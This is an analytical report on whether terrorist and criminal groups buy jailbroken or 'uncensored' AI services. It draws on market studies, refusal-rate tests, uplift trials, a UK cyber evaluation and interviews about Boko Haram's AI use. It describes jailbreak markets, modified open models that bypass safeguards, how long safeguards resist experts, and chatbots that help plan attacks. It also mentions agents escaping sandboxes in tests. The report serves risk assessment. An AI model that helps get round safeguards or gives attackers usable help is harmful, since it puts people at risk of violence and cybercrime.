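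Some sellers do provide a service that produces malware code on request. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security company Sophos tried the cheapest version of a subscription service that appeared on a hacking forum in August. Sophos asked for simple malware and received an explanation and source code, which it did not run. It could not verify the seller's claim to have a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters. Sophos thought, with low confidence, that the service used an open-weight model from Alibaba.

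These cases are too mixed to give a reliable fraud rate, but they do suggest that non-delivery is no longer a buyer's main problem. Most of these services answered questions, and the deception was about which model they used. Many fraudsters may never care, because a mediocre model is good enough for phishing emails.

### Prices and customers

| What the seller offers | Period | Advertised price |
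|---|---|---|
| The early services that Lin and colleagues found | 2023 | From $0.78 for 50 messages to $199 a month |
| "Uncensored" service that secretly relied on mainstream models, described by Ciancaglini and Sancho | 2025 | $300 a month |
| Subscription service that Sophos tried, described by Markovic | 2026 | $22 to $75 a month |
| General-purpose models sold as unrestricted hacking AI, according to Kommersant | 2026 | $60 to $700 |
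| The market as a whole, according to Rapid7 | 2026 | From a few dozen dollars to thousands for professional systems |

Advertised prices are a poor guide to what people pay. The service that Sophos tried listed higher prices on the forum than on its own website, and Rapid7 warns that prices keep changing because of takedowns, fraud and rebranding. There is no sign that prices have fallen steadily since 2023. A cell that can afford a pistol can afford almost everything in the table, so cost is unlikely to be what deters violent groups.

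Evidence on revenue is scarcer. Lin and colleagues identified two cryptocurrency addresses belonging to the most notorious early service and counted 84 incoming payments between July 20 and September 12, 2023, totaling $28,325, or about $337 each. The researchers call this a "staggering revenue", which seems exaggerated for a business with worldwide press coverage. The service was also one of three that took the researchers' payment and never sent them access. The figure therefore measures how much people were willing to pay for a criminal chatbot, but it is unknown how many of them received one.

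The leaked service had more than 4,000 registered users, about 200 of whom had paid. If each paid once, at a price between $60 and $700, the service earned between $12,000 and $140,000 in total. About 19 out of 20 registered users spent nothing, much like the forum users who kept asking for free access.

If one paying customer in 10,000 were a terrorist, a rate chosen only for illustration, 50 services with 200 customers each would have about one terrorist customer among them. The real rate could be much higher, but a market of businesses with a few hundred customers each cannot be serving large numbers of militants unless militants are a large share of those customers. None of these studies identified the customers, so they can't directly rule that out.

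### From commercial models towards open ones

Ciancaglini and Sancho report that, at the end of 2025, the market had settled around a few lasting sellers of jailbroken commercial models, and new brands no longer appeared every week. They found no models that criminals had built themselves. This is because training a competitive model costs far more than any of these businesses earns, while jailbreaking a commercial one gives a seller the benefit of the developer's spending for almost nothing. People could also download uncensored models and run them on their own machines, but Ciancaglini and Sancho judged none of these as powerful as the Google model they believed one service was using.

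Their evidence comes from close technical analysis of particular services and malware samples. They do not count sellers or customers, so "consolidated" is an expert impression rather than a measured market share.

More recent evidence suggests that criminal services increasingly use open-weight models. Two of the services that analysts examined this autumn probably or certainly ran on such models. Sophos noted that these products last longer than jailbreaks of commercial models. Two services are too few to establish a trend, but the quality gap that held sellers back is narrow. Positive Technologies and ITMO estimate that open-weight models match closed ones on cyber tasks after 5 to 13 months, according to Kommersant, so a seller who switches gives up at most about a year of progress.

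The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, also sees attackers using both routes. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), which three NCSC officials published on November 24, describes a "marked rise" since September in attacks in which people use AI agents. The attackers connect software that security professionals designed to test their own defences to "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", according to the officials, quoted in Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. An API is the connection through which programs use a model.

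This source comes closer than any other on resold access to showing that such access contributes to real attacks. The officials' quoted remarks do not include the number of attacks or how many involved a reseller. The officials say the tools have changed the speed, persistence and cost of attacks but give a typical attacker no new capability, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything they have seen.

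Attackers who use open models may not be buying anything. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike said his firm was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents, some of them running older open models. He called the safeguards on those models "easy to overcome", and an attacker whose request fails can start again (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). In one attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, an agent with very basic instructions found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes.

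The British report is hard to reconcile with Hughes and colleagues, who found little disruption of technical cybercrime. Timing explains part of the difference, because the last threads they studied date from July and the rise reported by the NCSC began in September. The sources also cover different groups, since Cambridge's archive captures forum users, many of them beginners, while the NCSC hears from organisations after an attack. A few capable attackers could cause most of those incidents without posting about them on a forum.

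### What security companies see, and what they gain

Much of what is known about this market comes from companies that sell protection against it. They read criminal forums, collect malware and investigate intrusions into their customers' networks. This gives them good information about advertisements and attacks on business networks, but very little about individual purchases. They have almost no information about buyers who ask a rented model about explosives, because those conversations never touch their customers' computers.

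Security companies also benefit when potential clients are worried. Hughes and colleagues argue that these companies have "clear incentives to present small-scale experimental adoption as a major phenomenon", and complain that the data behind company reports are generally not public. Rapid7 gives no sample size or method for its overview, in which it advises organisations to monitor jailbreak services and stolen AI accounts, and security companies sell that kind of monitoring.

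The detailed findings in Trend Micro's report are much more useful than its introduction, which overstates them. The introduction describes a move "from experimentation to industrialization" and a barrier to entry that "has collapsed". In the findings, Ciancaglini and Sancho describe a fairly stable market that still depends on other people's models. They doubt that malware that requests new code from an AI model during an attack will become mainstream, because the model's developer can disable it by cancelling its access key.

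The Positive Technologies study collected 55 documented uses of AI in cyberattacks. In five of them, the models acted with little or no human direction. Those five include legal searches for vulnerabilities and tests in which an agent escaped its sandbox, so fewer than five were autonomous attacks by criminals.

The security companies' reports still have value. Trend Micro exposed the service whose private model did not exist, Sophos said what it could not verify, and Positive Technologies found that a supposed hacking AI was summarising articles. Findings that make the threat look smaller deserve more trust because they run against a security company's commercial interest, although exposing a fake also brings publicity. Academics have leanings too. Lin and colleagues tend towards alarm, while Hughes and colleagues regard much of the debate about AI risk as hype. The NCSC has no product to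 sell, but its officials were writing to persuade organisations to fix their weaknesses.

### Does anyone sell help with weapons or attacks?

The advertisements are overwhelmingly about cybercrime and fraud. In the 2024 study, 93 per cent of the paid services and free chatbots could produce malicious code, 42 per cent phishing emails and 17 per cent scam websites. Sellers often included screenshots to demonstrate their products. These screenshots contained 45 sample requests, of which 35 were for malicious code, five for phishing emails and five for phishing sites. The 2025 study found that forum users mainly wanted uncensored models for erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking. Rapid7 adds forging documents, translating messages to victims and sorting stolen data. Hughes and colleagues found that the uses furthest advanced were spam, social media bots, manipulation of search results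 and some romance scams.

None of these studies reports a credible offer of help with chemical or biological weapons, or with planning a violent attack.

The designs of these studies made an offer of AI weapons advice hard to find. In 2023, Lin and colleagues counted a free chatbot only if it answered requests for malware, phishing emails or scam websites, so they would have excluded one built only for weapons advice. They searched markets for cybercrime tools and deliberately left out those for illegal drugs. In 2025, Lin and colleagues limited their analysis to hacking, malicious code and two kinds of sexual content, though they acknowledged that people could misuse the models in other ways. Hughes and colleagues had the best chance of noticing something unexpected, because they drew their themes from what they read. But they read cybercrime forums, where sellers would probably not advertise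 to terrorists.

A specialised product would also be bad business, because it would have few customers and attract police attention that sellers have good reason to avoid. The lack of advertisements is therefore unsurprising, and it is decent evidence against a trade in AI services built specifically for violence.

It is much weaker evidence about access, because a general-purpose service doesn't need to mention weapons. The seller whose product Sophos tried promised a system "that answers requests without moral or ethical restrictions". The quality tests don't show whether its answers would help a violent group, because the requests all concerned malware, phishing or scam sites. To find out, researchers would have to look for AI offers in arms markets and extremist channels, and test whether a beginner could solve harmless practical problems using answers from the services already on sale.

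## Controlled tests of what a bought AI service could add

A group that pays for an AI service gains only what it could not have had for free. A search engine, a free chatbot, a modified open model or a jailbreak that a member finds alone may provide most of the same help. In the make-or-buy comparison, q was the chance that a bought capability works. If b now stands for the chance of success with the best free alternative, the added uplift from the purchase is

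q − b

Testers usually compare AI with a search engine rather than a free AI model, which makes a purchase look more useful than it is. Suppose a cell would have a 5 per cent chance of success with a search engine, 12 per cent with a free AI model and 15 per cent with a paid service. A test against the search engine would show a gain of ten percentage points, but the paid service would add only three to what the free model offers. A paid service can even be worse than a free one. When Zhang and colleagues bought access to a Google model through resellers, it scored less than half its normal mark on medical questions, so a customer who trusted such a reseller might have done better with a free chatbot.

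### How often ordinary models agree to help

Free help with violence is fairly easy to find. In late 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as users planning school shootings, assassinations and synagogue bombings. Ten popular chatbots gave "actionable assistance" in roughly 75 per cent of responses and discouraged violence in 12 per cent, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Perplexity assisted every time and Meta AI 97 per cent of the time, while Anthropic's Claude discouraged violence 76 per cent of the time. The worst result matters more than the average because an attacker can choose the chatbot that assists most often.

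Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit, has run a broader test. It announced the results on July 1, 2026, in *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT*, and its executive director explained the method in more detail in *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026). The testers graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. They asked each question once, in English, and did not follow up or try a jailbreak. The questions covered 26 of the roughly 150 kinds of terrorist misuse in the organisation's catalogue.

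The models refused outright in 57 per cent of cases. In another 15 per cent they began with a refusal and then supplied the content. The graders judged that about a third of all responses, or roughly three-quarters of those that were not outright refusals, gave a would-be attacker usable help beyond what a web search would easily find.

Models complied with 17 per cent of requests that came with an openly harmful purpose, and with 42 per cent when the testers presented the same requests as research. Anyone can claim to be a researcher, so this framing raises b without any payment.

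Refusal rates also varied by subject. Models refused about 80 per cent of questions on explosives but only about a third of those on edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons and getting hold of firearms. A perfect bypass could therefore raise the share of answered questions by up to 80 percentage points for explosives but only about 33 for firearms, so a seller has less to offer a group that wants guns or knives.

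Two of the 27 models were modified open models; one complied with 89 per cent of requests and the other with 100 per cent. *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Tech Against Terrorism repeated the exercise in the autumn with more than 130 models and hundreds of requests, and that every modified model failed. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 out of 100 on the safety scale in its original form and about 3 after modification.

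Three in five models failed that round, but the standard was strict. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026) reports that a model failed if it scored below 90 or gave "one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject". A model that fully answers one in 500 mass-casualty questions would have a 45 per cent chance of failing a test with 300 of them. This standard is sensible for assessing the risk from an attacker who needs a single answer, but less informative about the risk from someone who needs reliable help for months.

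A group that only wants a model willing to answer any request can download one. Kitson reports that Tech Against Terrorism found more than 29,000 repositories promoting such models on Hugging Face in September. Hadley points out that running a model on private hardware involves no account and no logs. A paid service involves at least a payment and probably leaves some records, so it exposes the buyer to more risk than a free download. To be worth buying, it has to be noticeably better or much easier to use.

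### Why a compliant answer is not uplift

Llama 3.1 8B dates from 2024 and is small enough to run on a good home computer. Whoever modified it changed which questions it would answer, but not its knowledge of chemistry. A model like this can answer every question and get many of them wrong, which is why Hadley's organisation says that "a refusal rate is not a safety rating." Hadley also notes that removing safeguards can make a model perform worse than the original.

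The testers tried to allow for this in the July round. For each prompt, software ran equivalent web searches and collected what a competent person could have found in a comparable time. Graders then judged how much the model had added to those results. For chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive subjects, they also considered accuracy. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer on these subjects that went beyond public sources, and nine gave accurate material that someone could act on.

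However, this compares texts that nobody tried to use. A clearer answer might save a trained person time without helping a beginner. The comparison is also with searching rather than with free AI models, so "about a third" does not estimate what a buyer would gain.

Hadley calls every figure a lower bound because real users can rephrase a question or keep asking. That is right for how often models comply, but the uplift figures may not be lower bounds, since graders may overrate instructions that a beginner could not carry out.

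His other argument is that help accumulates. A model that never gives a recipe may still correct a misunderstanding, improve a plan or make a lonely person feel that somebody takes the project seriously. This is plausible, and a test with one question per conversation would miss it. But a free chatbot can do these things as well as a rented one, so the argument is mostly a reason to worry about ordinary products.

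### Beginners in the laboratory

Researchers have to observe people working to find out whether AI answers improve their practical ability. The research organisation Active Site did this between June and August 2025 with 153 beginners, randomly assigned to use either the leading AI models of the time or the internet alone. Participants attempted five laboratory tasks that together represented the process of producing a virus from genetic material.

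*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that 5.2 per cent of the AI group completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet group. Each group had about 77 people, so four completed it in the AI group and five in the internet group.

The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have made success somewhat less likely or more than twice as likely.

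The trial is evidence against a very large effect. If AI had raised completion to 30 per cent, the researchers would almost certainly have noticed. They could easily have missed a doubling from 6 to 12 per cent, because a trial needs about 350 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. A doubling might matter a great deal to a developer deciding whether a model is safe.

Beginners gain much more from AI when the work is done entirely on a computer. Researchers from Scale AI and SecureBio gave novices difficult biology problems of this kind, some of which took up to 13 hours. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Novices with AI also outscored experts without AI on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores.

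The contrast between 4.16 on screen and perhaps 1.4 in the laboratory is about what one would expect from older research on tacit knowledge. But the two studies used different people and different tasks, so the gap is only a rough measure of how much of the benefit is lost in laboratory work.

In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, nearly 90 per cent of participants also said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards, so a paid jailbreak would have added almost nothing for them. But the models often scored higher alone than the novices did when using them, which suggests that the novices were asking the wrong questions or overruling good answers. A service that asked the right questions on the customer's behalf could therefore add something even if the underlying model were free.

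All these models are now old, and safeguards have changed. Newer models may be much better at working out why a beginner's experiment failed, but only another trial can show whether that helps in the lab.

### A network attack with no human help

Cyberattacks are easier to test because the model can do the work itself. On December 1, 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, published the results of its hardest such test in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security and no planted weaknesses. The institute spent five months building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

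OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours at a cost of $168, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours at a cost of $429. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models also built and repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen before in its simulated networks.

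The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), warns that the results do not describe the public products. Testing without safeguards is an advantage for studying a criminal market, because a jailbreak can at best give the customer the model as it behaves without them. The results are therefore close to the most that a seller could offer with the same model and tools.

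The conditions also favoured the attacker. Nobody was defending the network while the models worked, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. Twelve successes out of 12 are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78 per cent, and every run was against the same network. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges built on real systems. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 34, but more than 60 per cent of the challenges remained unsolved.

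A bought AI service could add more if the seller supplies a good harness, the software that organises a model's work and connects it to tools. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. An inexpensive harness then closed the gap, according to *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026). A competent seller could therefore make a weaker model much more useful, but so could a competent attacker with free software.

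The cost figures help show which criminal services could be offering anything like this. The subscription that Sophos tried costs $22 to $75 a month. A typical run costs $168, so a seller who really provided GPT-6.2 Astra at that subscription price would lose money on the customer's first attack, unless the run was billed to a stolen account. The run also lasts about 15 hours, so a jailbreak would have to work for more than one answer, and OpenAI could notice what the model was doing during that time.

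Potential buyers of AI hacking services already have a fairly good free alternative in open-weight models. Hadley cites a joint British and American evaluation in July of Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published later that month. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step attack, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American systems, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits. Half an attack may be useless to the attacker, so a seller of jailbroken American models could add most by closing the remaining gap. If the lag of 5 to 13 months that Positive Technologies and ITMO estimated holds, open models will reach GPT-6.2 Astra's level sometime in 2027, and sellers will lose that advantage.

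Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer, so home users would need someone else to host it. Hadley worries about a modified frontier model running in a permissive country and open to anyone with an account. Such a service would have high q and no developer able to repair it. It would also need expensive hardware, and the criminal businesses whose accounts have leaked so far looked too small to pay for it.

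### How long safeguards hold up an expert

The AI Security Institute also measures how much work its own specialists need to defeat a developer's safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two models released six months apart. A universal jailbreak for biological misuse took about ten minutes of expert work on the earlier model and more than seven hours on the later one.

In spring 2026 the institute's specialists spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, and OpenAI then updated the safeguards. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the model was the second to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish. The difference between six hours and seven doesn't show that safeguards got weaker, because the subjects and models differ.

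These times are better for developers than ten minutes, but they are still very short for a business. At a hypothetical rate of $100 an hour, seven hours of a specialist's work would cost $700. Spread over 200 customers, that is $3.50 each, well below the $20 in the earlier example. At these prices, finding a bypass once is hardly an obstacle to a seller who has the skill.

An amateur without the experience of the institute's specialists might need weeks to do what took them hours, or might never succeed. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had an independent chance of working, an attacker would need about 12 attempts on average instead of two or three. Attempts are not independent, and each failure gives the developer another chance to notice the account, so the true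 difference is probably larger.

Safeguards that stop amateurs but not specialists give a group more reason to buy, even as the total danger falls. For example, suppose stronger safeguards cut the group's chance of success without the service (b) from 0.12 to 0.06, and its chance with the service (q) from 0.15 to 0.13. The group is less likely to succeed either way, but buying the service now adds seven percentage points instead of three. Free open models limit this effect, because b cannot fall below the chance of success that they give the group.

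### Comparing cyberattacks with physical weapons

The same model can matter much more in one domain than in another because an attack requires several steps, and AI can help with more of them in some domains. Suppose a physical attack needs correct information, materials, practised skill and delivery, with chances of 0.4, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.5. Multiplied together, these give a 2 per cent chance of success. Perfect advice would raise the chance of correct information to 1 and the total to 5 per cent, but no further, because advice alone does not provide materials or practised skill. In a cyberattack, software can supply the information and the skill, and carry out most of the steps.

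| Kind of attack | Closest test | What the AI did | What the attacker would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | AI Security Institute's network test | Compromised the network without human help | A target, a way in, and a reason to prefer this to violence |
| Biological weapon | Active Site's laboratory trial | Advised beginners, with no clear gain in finished work | Materials, equipment, practice and delivery |
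| Guns, knives and explosives | Tech Against Terrorism's prompt tests | Answered questions, often better than a web search | The weapon or its ingredients, practice, and someone to carry out the attack |

The 5 per cent in the example is two and a half times the starting figure, so a developer could fairly call the uplift large, even though a police officer could fairly say that the plot would almost certainly fail. The developer's view seems more useful for biological weapons, because one success could kill a great many people.

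Purchased AI could therefore add most to cyberattacks, the kind of attack in which violent groups have shown the least interest. That may be reassuring for now, but their preferences could change. A group that never considered hacking because it had no hackers might reconsider if the whole job cost $168.

For physical weapons, hiring a specialist makes good advice more useful, because someone with practical experience raises the 0.2 for skill in the chain. If the specialist brings skill up to 0.8, the total is 8 per cent without AI and 20 per cent with perfect information, so AI adds 12 points instead of the three it added for beginners. The gain would be smaller for a real specialist, who would already know much of the information. A criminal market could in principle supply both a specialist and AI, but none of the tests above included that combination.

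### The missing test

None of these tests had people use a real service from the criminal market to attempt anything like a violent plot. Lin and colleagues bought real services but asked them only for malware, phishing emails and scam websites. Tech Against Terrorism asked models about violence but did not test sellers' products. Active Site watched people work but did not give them the option of using a modified model or a purchased account.

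Researchers could get much closer to measuring what a bought service adds without giving anyone anything dangerous. They could set teams of volunteers harmless practical problems that require similar patience and troubleshooting, and randomly assign each team a free chatbot, a modified open model or a service bought that month. Some teams should include one trained person to represent the hired specialist. The researchers would have to report failed purchases along with the results, because q includes cases where a customer pays and receives nothing. They would also need to repeat the purchases during the trial, since a service that stops working in the third week of a two-month project is not equivalent to one that lasts.

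## Interviews and incident records on how militants obtain AI

The fullest account of how militants obtain AI concerns Boko Haram, a jihadist insurgency in northeastern Nigeria, and includes no known purchase from criminals. Other jihadists supplied laptops, helped set up accounts and taught commanders how to get past AI models' refusals. Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy learned this from 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. She published her study, *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*, on July 10, 2026.

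Boko Haram has two rival factions, Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which is aligned with Islamic State, and Jama'at Ahl as-Sunnah lid-Da'wah wa'l-Jihad (JAS), which is not. Former members of both described using AI. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* reports that conflict involving the insurgency has killed about 43,000 people since the early 2000s. An organisation that controls territory and can send 200 fighters on one attack has far more ways to obtain help than a four-person cell in a European city.

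### Who spoke, and about which years

Juelich, who had worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade, said in France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) that it took a lot of trust-building to get people to open up. Nobody can draw a random sample of former insurgents, so the 27 she interviewed can describe what happened around them, but their answers can't show how common it was across the organisation. She averaged about two interviews per person, which gave her a chance to go back over a story with the same person, though some of the 27 may have been describing the same events.

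Press accounts disagree about when the interviews took place. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) puts most of them in 2023 and 2024, and France 24 puts the last of them in mid-2025. In *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026), Juelich says she conducted them in summer 2025 and early 2026. The confusion probably arose because the interviewees were talking about earlier years. On the podcast *How Terrorist Groups are Using Artificial Intelligence* (Byman, Bacon and Juelich, 2026), Juelich said the study covers 2023 to early or mid-2025. Most of the methods date from before the end of 2024, according to The New York Times' *How terrorist groups are using A.I. to gain an edge in battle*, so the study is mainly about the chatbots of 2024.

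### Trainers, accounts and AI units

Former ISWAP members said foreign operatives held repeated in-person training sessions between 2023 and 2025. About 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters from across the faction's territory attended one session. The trainers, whom the Nigerians called "the white guys", used a projector to show how chatbots work and provided laptops with encryption software. A former commander said he had never seen OpenAI's logo before the training (Chow, 2026, *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks*).

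Help continued after the trainers left. Interviewees said that contacts linked to Islamic State gave them online advice on how to write prompts and what to do when a model refused. Contacts outside Nigeria also helped the factions manage accounts and paid subscriptions on several platforms. The models included ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek.

Both factions set up specialist AI units. ASIS International puts their size at five to 20 people. However, a former JAS commander described a unit of 23 that worked in a solar-powered room, according to *'Just ask Grok'* (2026), an Al Jazeera article republished by the Dominican Republic Post. The units included engineers, weapons specialists and bomb-makers, who asked the models questions, turned the answers into advice for commanders and trained other people.

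Only mid-ranking commanders and above were allowed to use the models, and ordinary fighters had to pass questions up to them or to the AI unit. Juelich explained on the podcast that Boko Haram has similar rules for phones and the internet, because it relies heavily on coercion and does not trust its foot soldiers. Passing questions up meant that a few trained people could serve a whole faction. Testing a model with randomly chosen novices would reveal little about such an organisation, where novices never use the model.

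Juelich found that the factions used AI before, during and after attacks. One of the simplest uses was identifying captured weapons. Boko Haram takes much of its equipment from soldiers, and fighters who seized an unfamiliar weapon used to contact Islamic State and wait for advice or a trainer. A commander could now ask a chatbot what the weapon was and how to maintain it. The group no longer needed its allies' expertise for this task, although allies had taught it to use AI.

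In the best-known episode, trenches around a Nigerian military base stopped an ISWAP motorcycle assault. Commanders reportedly asked a chatbot how riders could jump the trenches, and fighters then practised. Eighteen men reportedly died in training and eight mastered the jump (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1624*, 2026). Fighters reportedly crossed the trenches in a later assault.

The database's editor tentatively matched this to an attack on the town of Kukawa on November 25, 2024. The Nigerian news report behind that date does not mention AI, and its headline is about the "decisive defeat of Boko Haram" there. If the match is right, the riders got over the trenches but their side still lost. Even if it is wrong, the training deaths illustrate tacit knowledge, since the advice took minutes to obtain but more than two men died for each one who learned to use it.

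### Why allies are easier to deal with than sellers

Boko Haram built this capability with help from outsiders, who supplied skill, equipment, accounts and continuing support. A very good criminal service would offer roughly the same. The study is therefore strong evidence against assuming that each attacker must find their own way around the safeguards. Juelich told developers that they face "trained network and organized adversaries" who share the latest jailbreaks.

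But the trainers were fellow jihadists who wanted the group to succeed. None of the published accounts mentions a fee. Interviewees repeatedly said their training came from the wider Islamic State movement, while JAS members said theirs came through different jihadist contacts. Chow calls the trainers only "likely" members of the Islamic State network, because the identification rests on what former fighters understood at the time.

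In the make-or-buy comparison, an ally offers better terms than almost any seller. The illustrative purchase from a stranger was worth 15, with a price of 5 and a 0.3 chance of exposure. Suppose an ally offers the same help free, and the chance of exposure is only 0.05 because they already know each other. The help is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 0 − 0.05 × 100, or 45. A group that can get such an offer has little reason to look for a criminal seller.

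Criminals may still have been involved at an earlier stage. The published reports do not explain how the contacts outside Nigeria obtained the AI accounts, or where the trainers learned to get past refusals. The contacts could have signed up in their own names, used false details or bought from a reseller, and a commander being trained in a camp would not have known which. One purchase by a well-connected trainer could in principle supply several groups that never dealt with a criminal themselves.

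Boko Haram also wanted more help than its allies provided. Interviewees told Juelich that the group's main limitation was a shortage of people with technical expertise and skill in using AI. A hired specialist could fill that gap, but there is no sign that the group tried to hire one.

Groups can trade skills without sharing an ideology, as the IRA and the FARC did. Tricia Bacon of American University, who appeared on the podcast with Juelich, said that members of al-Shabaab, a Sunni jihadist group in Somalia, had received drone training in Yemen from the Houthis, a Shia movement, and were now teaching others. AI training could spread in the same way, but a small cell has little to offer in exchange and nowhere to host a trainer.

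### What former members can and cannot establish

The interviewees were recalling events from up to two or three years earlier. People who have left an insurgency may exaggerate its sophistication to interest a researcher, or play down their own part in it. They are more reliable about what they witnessed than about technical causes. Someone who attended a session with a projector can describe it well but may not know why a bomb exploded with more force than the last one.

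Several of the most striking quotations are claims about AI's effect on the group's attacks. One former fighter said the group used to send 200 men and once lost 60 of them, and that it learned from AI that sending 20 sometimes makes more sense. The group could have learned this from the losses alone. Another credited AI with larger explosions, though bomb-makers also improve with practice. Juelich does not measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities or claim that AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible.

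According to a passage of the report quoted by ASIS International, parallel improvements "enabled complex operations, such as coordinated multi-site drone attacks" that no single improvement could have made possible. Without an identified attack and evidence of what AI contributed to it, the passage is better read as an account of how small gains could add up.

Interviewees also said that the models gave wrong answers, so users sometimes had to "supplement with our brain", as Juelich paraphrased them. They reported that people died while experimenting with explosives after apparently following a model's instructions, though it is unclear whether the instructions were wrong or the users made a mistake. These admissions make the testimony more believable, because someone who only wanted to impress would probably have left them out.

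Google spokesman Karl Ryan told The New York Times that the company's experts had reviewed the work and found the responses "neither specific nor detailed enough to result in misuse". That is hard to reconcile with former members' accounts of practical gains, but both could be partly right. Google can speak only for its own model, and the group compared answers from several models. An experienced bomb-maker may also get more out of a vague answer than a reviewer expects.

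Juelich did not test the latest safeguards. AI companies say theirs have improved since 2024, which is probably true of at least some companies. But according to Juelich's article, the US Government Accountability Office reported on November 18, 2026, that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators prompted them. Like the refusal-rate tests, this shows that models can still be made to answer, but not that Boko Haram's particular methods still work.

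Graig Klein, a terrorism specialist at Leiden University, told France 24 that the interviews supported what his own research had begun to uncover. Company records could provide a more independent check. Interviewees said platforms had suspended some of their accounts, so the companies may hold logs that would confirm or contradict parts of what they said.

### Supporters who share for nothing

People who have never met a foreign trainer can get some of the same help online. Researchers from Tech Against Terrorism infiltrated a technical forum for Islamic State supporters, where members taught one another how to use AI and get around its restrictions, according to the Al Jazeera article. Islamic State has also circulated a "Guide to AI Tools and Risks" to its supporters, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Moonshot, a company that studies online extremism, has observed extremists sharing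 prompts and splitting the cost of subscriptions.

Jailbreaks are difficult to sell because a working prompt can be copied, and a believer may give it away to help the cause or gain status among friends. A criminal who spends two weeks on a jailbreak has to recover the cost before somebody posts an equivalent one for free. Supporters who need to split the price of a subscription are also unlikely to buy a service that charges $300 a month.

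Some extremists split the cost of AI access, which suggests that they care more about money than a cell about to carry out a mass killing would. Many of them are probably enthusiasts who will never attack anyone. If they share an ordinary subscription, the developer sees several people's questions in one account, which makes the account more conspicuous and links its users to each other.

Anyone can join some of the channels where jailbreaks are shared for free, as Tech Against Terrorism's researchers demonstrated, so police officers and developers' employees can read what is posted there too. A seller has a commercial reason to keep a jailbreak secret, so a rented one may keep working longer. Beginners also can't tell which advice in a forum is good, and they can't count on strangers to help when it fails. The main difference between Boko Haram's contacts and a forum was that the contacts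 answered when the group needed help.

### Attackers who simply asked

Some attackers have used an ordinary chatbot without anyone's help. On January 1, 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army special forces soldier, shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel just before the vehicle exploded. Police found that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI said the chatbot had given him publicly available information and warned him against illegal activity. Livelsberger left political complaints behind, but the FBI described his death as a suicide, so whether he counts as a politically violent attacker is debatable. His military background also makes it hard to tell how much the chatbot helped him.

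In May 2025, Guy Bartkus bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. He believed that people should not be brought into existence without their consent. Investigators said he had used an AI chat application to research explosives. Prosecutors alleged that Daniel Park, who shared his beliefs, had sent him large amounts of an explosive ingredient and stayed at his home before the attack. Park died in custody before trial.

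If the allegation is true, Bartkus got information from an ordinary AI product and materials from an ideological ally, and did not need a criminal service for either.

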